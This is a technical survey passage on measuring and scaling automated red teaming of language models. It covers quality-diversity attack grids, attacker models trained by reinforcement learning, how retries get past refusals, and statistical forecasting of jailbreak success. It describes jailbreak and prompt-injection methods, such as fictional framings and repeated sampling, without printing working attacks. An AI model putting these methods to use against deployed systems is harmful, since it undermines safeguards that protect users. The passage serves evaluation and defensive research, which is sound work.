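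| Method | Coverage | QD-score | Average score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 45.5 | 0.51 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |

QDRT beat the other trained attackers only because it filled more cells, since its average attack was no stronger than theirs. The pattern was similar on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, where QDRT covered 98% of the grid and GFlowNets covered 75% and 80%, respectively.

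Rainbow Teaming filled only 40% of this grid, although it had filled every cell of its own. One likely reason is that the two teams labelled prompts differently. Samvelyan and colleagues put each prompt in the cell it was written for, without checking that it had the intended style. Wang and colleagues had judge models label the finished prompts, so several prompts meant for different cells could end up in the same one.

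The QD-scores may also be too high, because Llama Guard both scored the attacks and supplied the reward for training the attackers. When Samvelyan and colleagues selected prompts by Llama Guard score, the prompts did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, so the researchers had a judge compare pairs of responses instead.

### The same attacks on a different grid

Both measures depend on the descriptors. Suppose a team has five attacks:

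| Technique | Goal | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | Fraud | Short | 0.9 |
| Role play | Fraud | Long | 0.5 |
| Fiction | Fraud | Short | 0.8 |
| Slang | Fraud | Short | 0.6 |
| Dialect | Hacking | Short | 0.7 |

With four techniques and two goals, the grid has eight cells. The two role-play attacks compete for one cell and the stronger wins, so four cells are full. The team could also merge role play with fiction and slang with dialect, or split every cell by length:

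| Grid | Filled cells | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged: 2 techniques × 2 goals | 3 of 4 | 75% | 2.2 |
| Original: 4 techniques × 2 goals | 4 of 8 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Split: 4 techniques × 2 goals × 2 lengths | 5 of 16 | 31% | 3.5 |

Merging cells raised coverage and lowered the QD-score, while splitting them did the opposite. A team could therefore improve either measure by changing the cells, without finding any new attacks.

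*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) presents a method that evolves a short description of an attack (a strategy and a way of encoding the text) and builds the prompt from it. Six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length make a grid of 216 cells. With up to 900 prompts per model, the search filled 36 cells, or 16.7% of the grid. Without prompt length, the grid would have only 36 cells. The search found at least ten combinations of strategy and encoding per model, so the same attacks would have covered between 28% and 100% of this smaller grid.

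The targets were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small coding model without dedicated safety training. The coding model complied under all six strategies. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each complied under two, but not the same two, and Claude gave only ambiguous responses. Mitra suggests that the search couldn't improve its attacks on Claude because they all had the same score. The results are weak evidence about real harm, since every prompt contained a placeholder instead of a specific harmful request and the judge only looked for refusal phrases. The study also has no baseline, so it can't show whether MAP-Elites did better than random combinations.

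Attacks in different cells of a sensible grid can still repeat the same steps. T-MAP filled an average of 37 of its 64 cells with fully realised attacks, but all its prompts together produced only about 22 different successful tool sequences. At least 15 of the 37 attacks must therefore have made the agent follow the same tool sequence as another attack in the grid. *T-MAP* counts tool sequences separately because a search could fill most of an archive by presenting one sequence in many styles.

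### Grouping attacks without a fixed grid

A search can also form groups from the attacks it finds. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) sorts similar prompts into "species" and uses the species to decide which prompts to change or combine next. This removes the need to list kinds of attack in advance, but someone still has to define similarity.

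They tried two measures of similarity. The first compares the meaning of prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. The second asks a language model whether each prompt implies the other. They also tried two rules for forming species. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the best-scoring member. Under the chain rule, it can join by being close to any member that has enough close neighbours, so two prompts in a species may be linked only through other prompts.

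They first applied each combination to the same 3,139 prompts, then used each combination in ten searches against Llama 3.1 8B. Each search had 2,000 trials, and OpenAI's moderation model scored the responses from 0 to 1.

| Similarity | Rule | Species among the 3,139 prompts | Species at the end of a search | Average score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 356 | 89 | 0.69 |
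| Embeddings | Chain | 167 | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 463 | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | | | | 0.60 |

(The last two columns give the median search.) At other similarity thresholds, the same 3,139 prompts formed anywhere from 1 to 488 species. The number of species is therefore a poor measure of how varied a set of attacks is.

The chain rule scored higher than the leader rule, but the 95% intervals for the difference included zero on both measures, so ten searches weren't enough to establish an advantage. Neither rule consistently kept the best prompts more varied, and these prompts became less varied during the search in every version.

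The two versions that reached 0.80 found very different attacks. With embeddings, the species whose best prompt scored above 0.9 covered 20 topics. With implication, nearly all the grouped prompts belonged to one species. The ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9 covered only seven topics, and almost half of those prompts were on the same topic. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, group structure, variety of wording and topics together.

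### Averages over cells and empty cells

Because each cell keeps only its best attack, the share of cells with a success is much higher than the success rate of a typical attack. Suppose every attack works 10% of the time. Then 10% of cells hold a success after one trial per cell, 65% after 10 trials, and 99.5% after 50, even though the target is equally robust throughout. Rainbow Teaming's 92% similarly reflects hundreds of trials per cell as well as the weakness of Llama 2.

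The average also doesn't show the worst case. Each elite gives only a lower bound for its cell, because a better attack may exist there. If fraud attacks always work and all others fail, a grid with ten goal categories averages 10%, which would mislead a company worried mainly about fraud.

Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one. In red teaming, a cell may lack a successful attack because the target resists that kind of attack or because the team hardly tried. In *T-MAP*, a single prompt per cell left 98% of cells without a fully realised attack. With 300 prompts, the full method left 42%, so most of the cells that had looked safe were vulnerable.

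A team can fix this by setting a minimum number of trials for every cell. Seven trials in each of 20 cells would use 140 of its 200 trials. If attacks of one kind work 30% of the time, there is an 8% chance that seven independent trials all fail. Successive rewrites of one prompt are not independent, so some of the seven should start from scratch. The team's report should give the number of trials in each cell and distinguish cells where every attack failed from cells the team never tried.

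### Re-running and relabelling the kept attacks

Chance also affects which attacks a cell keeps. Suppose an attack that works 20% of the time succeeds on its only trial, and then an attack that works 90% of the time also succeeds. If the judge scores only success or failure, the two tie and the weaker attack stays. Flageat and Cully (2023) explain in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* that standard methods accumulate such "lucky" solutions when results vary between runs. With finer scores, the problem can grow over time, because only an even luckier result can replace a lucky one.

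They check their results with a *corrected archive*. They rerun every kept solution many times, work out its typical score and descriptors, and put it in an empty grid under the usual rules. They calculate coverage and the QD-score from that grid. Coverage can fall as well as the scores, because some solutions turn out to belong in other cells. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) also reports the loss between the original and corrected figures, which shows how much of the original result came from luck.

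Flageat and Cully used 512 runs per solution, which is practical in a robot simulator but not with an AI agent. A red team could manage five. If 12 of the 20 cells hold a successful attack after 140 trials, re-running each of those attacks five times takes the remaining 60 trials. The team should count how many of the five runs succeed. Counting an attack as successful if any run works would again hide the role of luck, since an attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

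The search can also re-run attacks it has already found. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) uses a quarter of each round's trials to retest solutions taken from the archive. These solutions then compete for a place again with updated scores and descriptors. Each cell also holds up to seven reserves in case its elite moves to another cell or scores worse than before. On standard test problems, the method matched or beat the best earlier ones.

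Re-running old attacks is a poor way to test a fix. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,200 prompts from their searches. The success rate of 300 other prompts from the same kind of search fell from 92% to 0.3%, but prompts from a new search against the retrained model still succeeded 39% of the time.

Finally, someone who didn't run the search should label the kept attacks without seeing which cells they came from. Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles of their prompts and then recalculated the QD-scores. QDRT's scores fell by 2% to 10% but stayed above those of the other trained attackers on all three targets. This suggests that QDRT's styles do vary, though the risk categories and scores still came from Llama Guard. In the 20-cell example, a colleague might sort the 12 successful attacks into only eight kinds. The team should then report eight kinds of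 weakness and list the attacks under each, so readers can judge whether the kinds differ.

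## Training a model to generate attacks

A search has to start again for each new goal or target. A team with enough computing power can instead train a language model to write attacks, then ask it for an attack for any goal. Training uses far more trials than most searches, but the trained model may need only one try per goal.

### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Each round has four steps:

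1. The attacker receives a prompt with a goal and writes several attacks.
2. The target answers each attack.
3. A judge scores the answers.
4. A training algorithm updates the attacker to make successful attacks more likely and failed ones less likely.

Many recent studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attacks on the same goal with one another. Each attack gets an *advantage*,

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

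where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 4 of 16 phishing attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group, which makes training against a robust target slow to start.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to attack GPT-4.1 over several turns (*Learning to Attack and Defend*, 2026). Its success rate on HarmBench goals rose from 60% to 91%, and it reached 82% to 89% against three smaller models that it hadn't attacked in training. Models that had only had their safety training removed succeeded at most 55% of the time as attackers.

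Training helps less on new kinds of goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to turn short descriptions of goals into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and scoring rubrics. A small attacker model trained on this material succeeded in 85% of attempts at familiar goals, up from 34% without training. On goals left out of training, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. An attacker trained against a different target reached 38% on those goals, although it had looked weaker on the familiar ones.

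### Why rewarding only success reduces variety

A reward for success is the same for 16 different working attacks as for 16 copies of one. Suppose 8 of the 16 phishing attacks use a fictional story and 3 of those succeed, while the other 8 use various techniques and 1 succeeds. The average advantage is +0.29 for the stories and −0.29 for the rest. The update will therefore favour stories, even though another technique also worked.

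Small differences in success rate add up over many updates. Suppose an attacker starts by using five techniques equally often. One of them, fiction, works 30% of the time, and the others each work 20% of the time. As a simplification, assume each update sets a technique's share of attacks to its share of the latest successes.

| Updates | Share of attacks using fiction | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
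| 0 | 20% | 22% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 5 | 65% | 27% |
| 10 | 94% | 29% |

After ten updates, the success rate has risen by only seven percentage points. The attacker has almost stopped using four techniques that would each still work one time in five.

### How much variety three attackers lost

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attacker settled on a few fictional framings. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) reproduced the effect by training the same 14-billion-parameter base model against a different target. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals before every update. After every second update, Tava also trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked.

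To measure variety, Tava had each attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals and converted them into embeddings. The measure, attack diversity retention, compares the trained attacker with the untrained one:

retention = sum of d for the trained attacker / sum of d for the untrained attacker,

where d is the average distance between the attacks on one goal, and the sums run over the goals. A value of 0.75 means that the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread. In the table, each cell shows the retention, then the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded against the original target.

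| Attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 4% | 1 / 0% | 1 / 0% |
| 8 | 1.08 / 42% | 0.84 / 4% | 0.79 / 35% |
| 16 | 0.67 / 92% | 0.77 / 38% | 0.79 / 58% |
| 24 | 0.63 / 85% | 0.61 / 58% | 0.63 / 77% |

Success also kept rising during training, even though the target was learning to refuse. The median success rate went from 4% over the first three updates to 40% over the last three.

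In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so a check after a few updates would have missed the loss. The attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to be more similar on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final figures to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains part of the loss.

The mix of techniques changed too. Fictional and hypothetical framings made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. By the final update, their share was 79% in one run but only 32% in another, so attackers trained the same way can end up relying on different techniques.

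All three runs used the same 26 goals and one automated judge. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may make the reported confidence intervals too narrow.

### Where the narrowing begins

One possible cause is that fewer kinds of attack work as the target learns to refuse more of them. Tava tested this and other explanations with three new runs in a second November paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026).

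| Run | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Target retrained regularly | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Target never retrained | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Target retrained, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker lost variety sooner against a target that never changed, so the target's training can't be the main cause of the loss. Retraining the target seems only to have delayed it. The timing is uncertain, though, because each setup was run only once, and the first two runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, when their setups were still the same.

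Tava concludes that the narrowing begins between the judge's score and the attacker's next attacks. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than valid attacks were overall. The reward therefore favoured a narrower group from the start. In the new runs, attacks that most resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure.

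By the last few updates, at least 80% of the attacks in two of the runs began with the same four words. When the target was retrained regularly, the attacker produced fewer attacks with other openings even though they worked nearly as well. Late in training, they succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks with the most common opening.

This evidence doesn't prove that the reward causes the narrowing. Tava didn't try a different reward, or measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. The favoured attacks may also have exploited a preference of the judge instead of a weakness in the target.

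A measure based on shared three-word phrases showed no comparable loss of variety, so a team that checked only for repeated wording would have missed the loss.

### Rewarding variety

The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty as well as success. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) does this in a warm-up stage, because a strict reward early in training tends to keep the attacker on the first approach that works. The warm-up rewards differences between groups of attacks. It also checks that each attack is still aimed at its goal, since an attacker could otherwise earn the novelty reward by changing the subject.

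Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity loss, a penalty for attacks that resembled a reference set from the untrained model. In one setup, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised both variety and success on new ones. When they added it to their best setup, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. They ran each setup only once, and a different balance between the two rewards might have prevented the collapse.

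Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded the attacker model for less predictable word choices, but this worked poorly. The average distance between attacks rose from 0.30 to 0.34, while the success rate fell from 84% to 73%. The attacker used documentaries and training courses as settings, as well as novels, but still hid the request inside a harmless scenario. A stronger version of the reward made the attacks incoherent. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new words.

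He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained a model to generate prompt injection attacks. They split attacks into recurring components and rewarded a successful attack when the components already found couldn't account for it.

They also showed why variety matters to a developer. In training against the same model, the existing attacker PISmith succeeded 69% of the time and another, RL-Hammer, 33%. He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model to resist each attacker's successful attacks and tested both copies with three new attacks. The strongest new attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith had succeeded about twice as often, but its attacks were less useful for training the model, probably in part because the successful ones were so alike.

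*Active Attacks* (2025) periodically updates the target and resets the attacker to its original state, so that the attacker doesn't keep exploiting old weaknesses. However, each new attacker has to learn from the beginning.

### Starting from varied cases

A team can also create variety before it trains or refines anything. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that use tools. A language model first lists specific harms that could result from an agent's tools, such as leaking a password. It then writes several test cases for each harm. Its input includes the earlier cases, and each new case must differ from them in either the sequence of tool calls or the source of the attack, which can be the user or something the agent reads.

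For each agent and risk category, SIRAJ produced 30 cases with an average of 28.4 different tool sequences. Writing all 30 independently in one step produced 15.6 sequences. An existing benchmark had 5.8, but it had far fewer cases. With equal numbers of cases, SIRAJ had 6.6, so its advantage over the benchmark came mostly from having more cases.

An attacker then rewrites the cases that the agent refuses, trying up to three times for each. Its training reward includes points for keeping the original harm, intent and tool sequence, which discourages it from turning every case into the same attack. It can still use the same persuasive technique each time. The figures for variety describe the starting cases, not the finished attacks.

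The attacker is an 8-billion-parameter model that learned first from examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and then through reinforcement learning against GPT-5-mini. On cases that GPT-5 had refused, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 52% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26% for the same model without this training. It was still weaker than DeepSeek-R1 on agents whose tools were all ones it had not seen in training.

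### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

Success and variety aren't the only things a team may want. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safety policy with 14 categories of harm, instead of a list of goals, and scores an attacker on three measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of categories in which more than 10% of the attacks are successful and not near-copies.
- *Diversity* is the average number of topics among up to 1,000 successful attacks in each category.
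- *Fidelity* is how closely the attacks resemble real users' prompts, judged by how predictable they are to a small model trained on such prompts. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the attacks have twice the perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model.

Hu and colleagues trained attackers on pairs of successful and failed prompts and controlled the balance through their choice of pairs. For more diversity, they removed similar successes. For more fidelity, they added pairs in which both prompts worked but one was more natural. These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B:

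| Attacker | Categories covered | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained for diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Trained for fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Trained for both | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone produced attacks that covered the most categories but were less varied and less natural than the untrained model's. Removing similar examples nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four points. Training for both success and variety beat the untrained attacker on every measure, but no version was best on all of them.

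The right balance of coverage, fidelity and diversity depends on what the attacks are for. A team looking for flaws needs broad coverage, while one estimating harm in everyday use needs attacks that resemble that use. A developer who wants material for safety training needs diverse attacks. But an attacker can get a high diversity score by varying only the topic, for example by using one fictional framing on 300 subjects.

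### The trials that a small budget leaves out

A team could run a trained attacker once on each of 200 goals and report 200 trials, but that count would leave out most of the effort behind the result. Each of Tava's first three runs used 36,864 attacks in training, 184 times as many as those 200 trials, and the judge had to score every response.

Padmakumar and colleagues had 36,220 training prompts and generated five attacks for each, so one pass through the data took about 181,000 trials. Their best attacker needed three passes, or about 45 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

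Attempts on other models are also easy to overlook. In one test, Hu and colleagues used an untrained attacker to write 1,000 prompts for each goal. They ran each prompt five times on two small open models, collecting 10,000 responses per goal, and then sent at most the 30 best prompts to the real target. At least one succeeded on 99.5% of goals for GPT-4o and 96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now outdated.

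The team should report trials on the target separately from trials on other models. Only trials on the target could alert its owner, but both kinds count towards the attacker's effort. The team should also report the number of judge calls and whether the attacker trained on the same target or the same goals.

Reusing an attacker lets one training run serve several tests, but the attacker may become less effective as the target changes. When Hu and colleagues repeatedly strengthened a target against earlier attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 48% to 39% over two rounds, even though they retrained the attacker each time.

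More training isn't always better. In the study by Padmakumar and colleagues, success on some of the new goals peaked after the first training pass. The team should keep earlier versions of the attacker and choose among them using goals left out of both training and the final test.

### When a low rate reflects a narrow attacker

An attacker learns to exploit only weaknesses that its training targets have and its judge detects. Padmakumar and colleagues found that one automated detector missed harmful code in some programming languages. An attacker trained with that detector would get no reward for eliciting harmful code in those languages and would learn to avoid it. A later target could be vulnerable to such attacks and still get a low attack success rate.

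A team that sees a low success rate on a new target should first run the attacker on the target it was trained against. If the attacker fails there too, something is probably wrong with the setup. If it works, the new target may be more robust or may have different weaknesses.

To tell whether a low success rate reflects a weak attacker or a robust target, the team can run attacks from another source on the same goals. Suppose the trained attacker succeeds in 2 of 100 trials and a library of known attacks succeeds in 12 of 100. The difference is about 2.8 standard errors, so the low rate reflects the attacker's weakness more than the target's robustness. If the library also fails, the team can check further with a second attacker trained on a different target with a different judge.

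Someone should also sort the attempts by technique, including the failures. If 180 of 200 attempts use fiction, the result is mainly evidence about fiction, because the other 19 techniques in the running example have been tried about once each.

### When a high rate reflects one flaw

If the trained attacker succeeds in 120 of 200 trials, the target may have many weaknesses, or the attacker may have found one and used it 120 times. The simplest check is again to sort the successes by technique, and the report should give the number of techniques alongside the success rate.

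A stronger test is to fix the most common weakness in a copy of the target and attack the copy. The team should retrain the original attacker against the copy or use a different method, because if the original attacker uses only one technique, it will fail whether or not other weaknesses remain. If the new attacks also succeed often, the original success rate came from more than one weakness.

The judge needs checking too, because training rewards its mistakes as much as real successes. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on a single goal with a simple detector as the judge, the attacks were less complex and more often exploited the detector. The usual correction for judge error can also fail if it uses an error rate measured on ordinary attacks. Suppose a judge wrongly scores 5% of ordinary failures as successes, but 30% of the trained attacker's failures, and catches 90% of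 real successes. If the true success rate is 10%, the measured rate will be 36%, and a correction based on the 5% figure will leave it at about 36%. People should label a sample of the trained attacker's own results, including attacks that the judge scored as failures.

Finally, the team can run the same attacks on a different target, as Tava suggests. If they work only on the original, they probably exploit a weakness specific to it. If they appear to work on every target, the targets may share a weakness or the judge may be making the same mistake on all of them. Human labels can show which.

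## Splitting trials between new attacks and repeats

A team also has to decide how often to run each attack. With 200 trials, it can run 200 attacks once each, 20 attacks ten times each, or anything in between. Repeats matter because the target behaves partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove this randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

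### Why one trial each is best for an average

Suppose the team draws m attacks at random and runs each of them r times. The variance of true success rates across all attacks is the between-attack variance, b. The result of a single attack also varies from run to run. For an attack that works with probability p, the variance of one run is p(1 − p), and the average of this across all attacks is the within-attack variance, w.

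Running an attack r times divides its run-to-run variance by r but does nothing about the differences between attacks. The measured rate of one randomly drawn attack therefore has variance b + w/r. Averaging over m attacks divides this by m:

variance of the mean rate = b/m + w/(m × r).

If m × r is fixed at 200, the second term is always w/200. The first term is smallest when m is as large as possible, so the best plan for estimating an average is 200 attacks with one trial each.

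Suppose one attack in ten works half the time and the others never work. The true average success rate is 5%, b is 0.0225 and w is 0.025.

| Attacks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 20 | 4.9 points |

With only ten attacks, the standard error is about as large as the rate. A team that treated these 200 results as independent trials would underestimate it, because the usual formula would still give 1.5 points.

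Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to coding tests in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two versions of the prompt. About 80% of the time, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed, so the repeats added little. Even endless repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. Attack results may vary more between runs, since the coding tests used a low temperature of 0.3.

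One trial each stops being best if a new attack costs much more than another run of an old one. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs as

r = √(w × cost of a new attack / (b × cost of one run)).

If writing and checking a new attack uses as much of the budget as ten runs, the example gives r = 3.3, or about three runs per attack.

A team can also run out of attacks. If it has 200 trials and only wants the average rate for a library of 40 attacks, differences between attacks no longer add error once it has run all 40, and the other 160 trials should go to repeats. If it wants to generalise beyond the library, new wordings may be more useful than exact repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on a knowledge test, so its plan used every question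 before rewording any prompts.

Repeats can also help show how precise an estimate is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the possible error. When repeats rarely disagree, the method can give a narrower interval at the same confidence level. On a coding benchmark, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

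### Why retries change the answer

Imagine two chatbots, each with a one-shot success rate of 1%. On chatbot A, every attack works 1% of the time. On chatbot B, one attack in 100 always works and the others never do. A team that runs 200 random attacks once each will get about two successes on either chatbot and cannot tell them apart.

An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once against chatbot A, but only a 1% chance against chatbot B. Switching to a new random attack on every try would give 63% against both. The variance is all within attacks for chatbot A and all between attacks for chatbot B. Running each attack once measures only the sum of the two variances, so the team has to repeat some attacks to separate them. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs of each item were enough for a usable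 estimate.

Repeating plain requests can be enough to get past a model's refusals. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to the old model Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, at the default temperature of a common program for running open models. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses each, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once according to a judge model, and 100% according to a check for refusal phrases. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and the phrase check would count these as successes.

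CAISI also tested repeated attack attempts on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 82% after two attempts and practically 100% after 25. The actual result lies between chatbot A and chatbot B. In more than half of the cases where the first attempt failed, a later one succeeded, but all 25 attempts failed in about a fifth of all cases.

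### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Few evaluators can try every goal thousands of times, as an attacker can. In January 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed SABER, a method for predicting the success rate after many tries from the results of fewer tries. It makes predictions for goals rather than single attacks, and each try can use a new version of the attack.

SABER assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, the same family of curves that Thompson sampling uses. If a goal's chance is θ, all K tries fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴷ. Averaging this over a Beta(α, β) distribution gives

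Success@K = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + K)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + K)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large K, this is close to

Success@K ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

The share of unbroken goals therefore shrinks by the same factor each time K grows tenfold. The factor is 0.40 when α is 0.4 and 0.10 when α is 1, so a larger α means faster growth in risk. (One passage of the paper states this the wrong way round.)

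This is much slower than for a single goal, where the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the difference to goals with success rates near zero. Attacks succeed on the easy goals early, and the average across goals then depends on the hard ones that remain. One model in the paper's jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B, had too few of these hard goals to show the slow pattern.

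To use SABER, a team makes n tries on each goal, counts the successes and finds the α and β that best fit the counts. The most accurate version then extends the curve from the measured Success@n:

Success@K ≈ 1 − (1 − Success@n) × (n/K)^α.

If attacks succeed on 60% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted share for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 tries on each goal to establish the true rates, then gave SABER a random 100 of those tries. Its predictions of Success@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that treated each goal's measured rate as exact. The baseline's predictions are too low because it assumes that a goal with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. In one case the true rate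 was 92.6%, the baseline predicted 77.2%, and SABER predicted 89.4%.

The same curve can estimate how many tries an attacker needs. In one test with 200 tries per goal, SABER predicted that breaking 95% of the goals would take 466 tries, and the true number was 484.

These tests used 15,900 trials, with 100 tries on each of 159 goals, which is far more than 200. In simulations with a fixed total, Feng and colleagues estimated α and β most precisely with about five to ten tries per goal, so a team with 200 trials could make ten tries on each of 20 goals. But if the true values were α = 0.4 and β = 4, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.25 for α. The prediction for 1,000 tries could easily be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

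Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the same kind of model but always try the goal with the fewest successes so far, or the one with the fewest tries if several are tied, instead of dividing tries equally. Goals that break 25% and 75% of the time will both almost certainly break within 100 tries. But a goal with a 1% rate has a 63% chance of breaking within 100 tries, compared with 10% for a goal with a 0.1% rate, so it helps to measure low rates well. On simulated data with a few very hard goals, this rule was far more accurate than equal division. On real data, the researchers couldn't separate its benefit from that of the better model.

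### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

SABER predicts what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same goals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a few hundred prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of many thousands of new prompts will be. It measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to the prompt shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

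The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest. It fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then extends the line to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, justifies this approach.

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the top prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top prompt in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the top prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about one in 460, and the top prompt in 100,000 about one in 60.

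To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's word probabilities, which requires one pass per prompt and no sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now outdated.

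The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

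The forecasts can also help divide a budget between attackers. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer. Their choice was right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing whichever model was better more often would have been right 54% of the time.

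A company can do this with little compute for its own model because it can read the word probabilities. Testers who see only the responses would need tens of thousands of runs to measure a probability of one in 10,000 for a single prompt.

### Attacks that succeed only sometimes

A fraudster who wants one phishing email can throw away the failures, but someone who plants instructions in a document that an agent will read only once needs an attack that works reliably. If an attack works half the time, ten tries have a 99.9% chance of including at least one success, but only a 0.1% chance of all succeeding.

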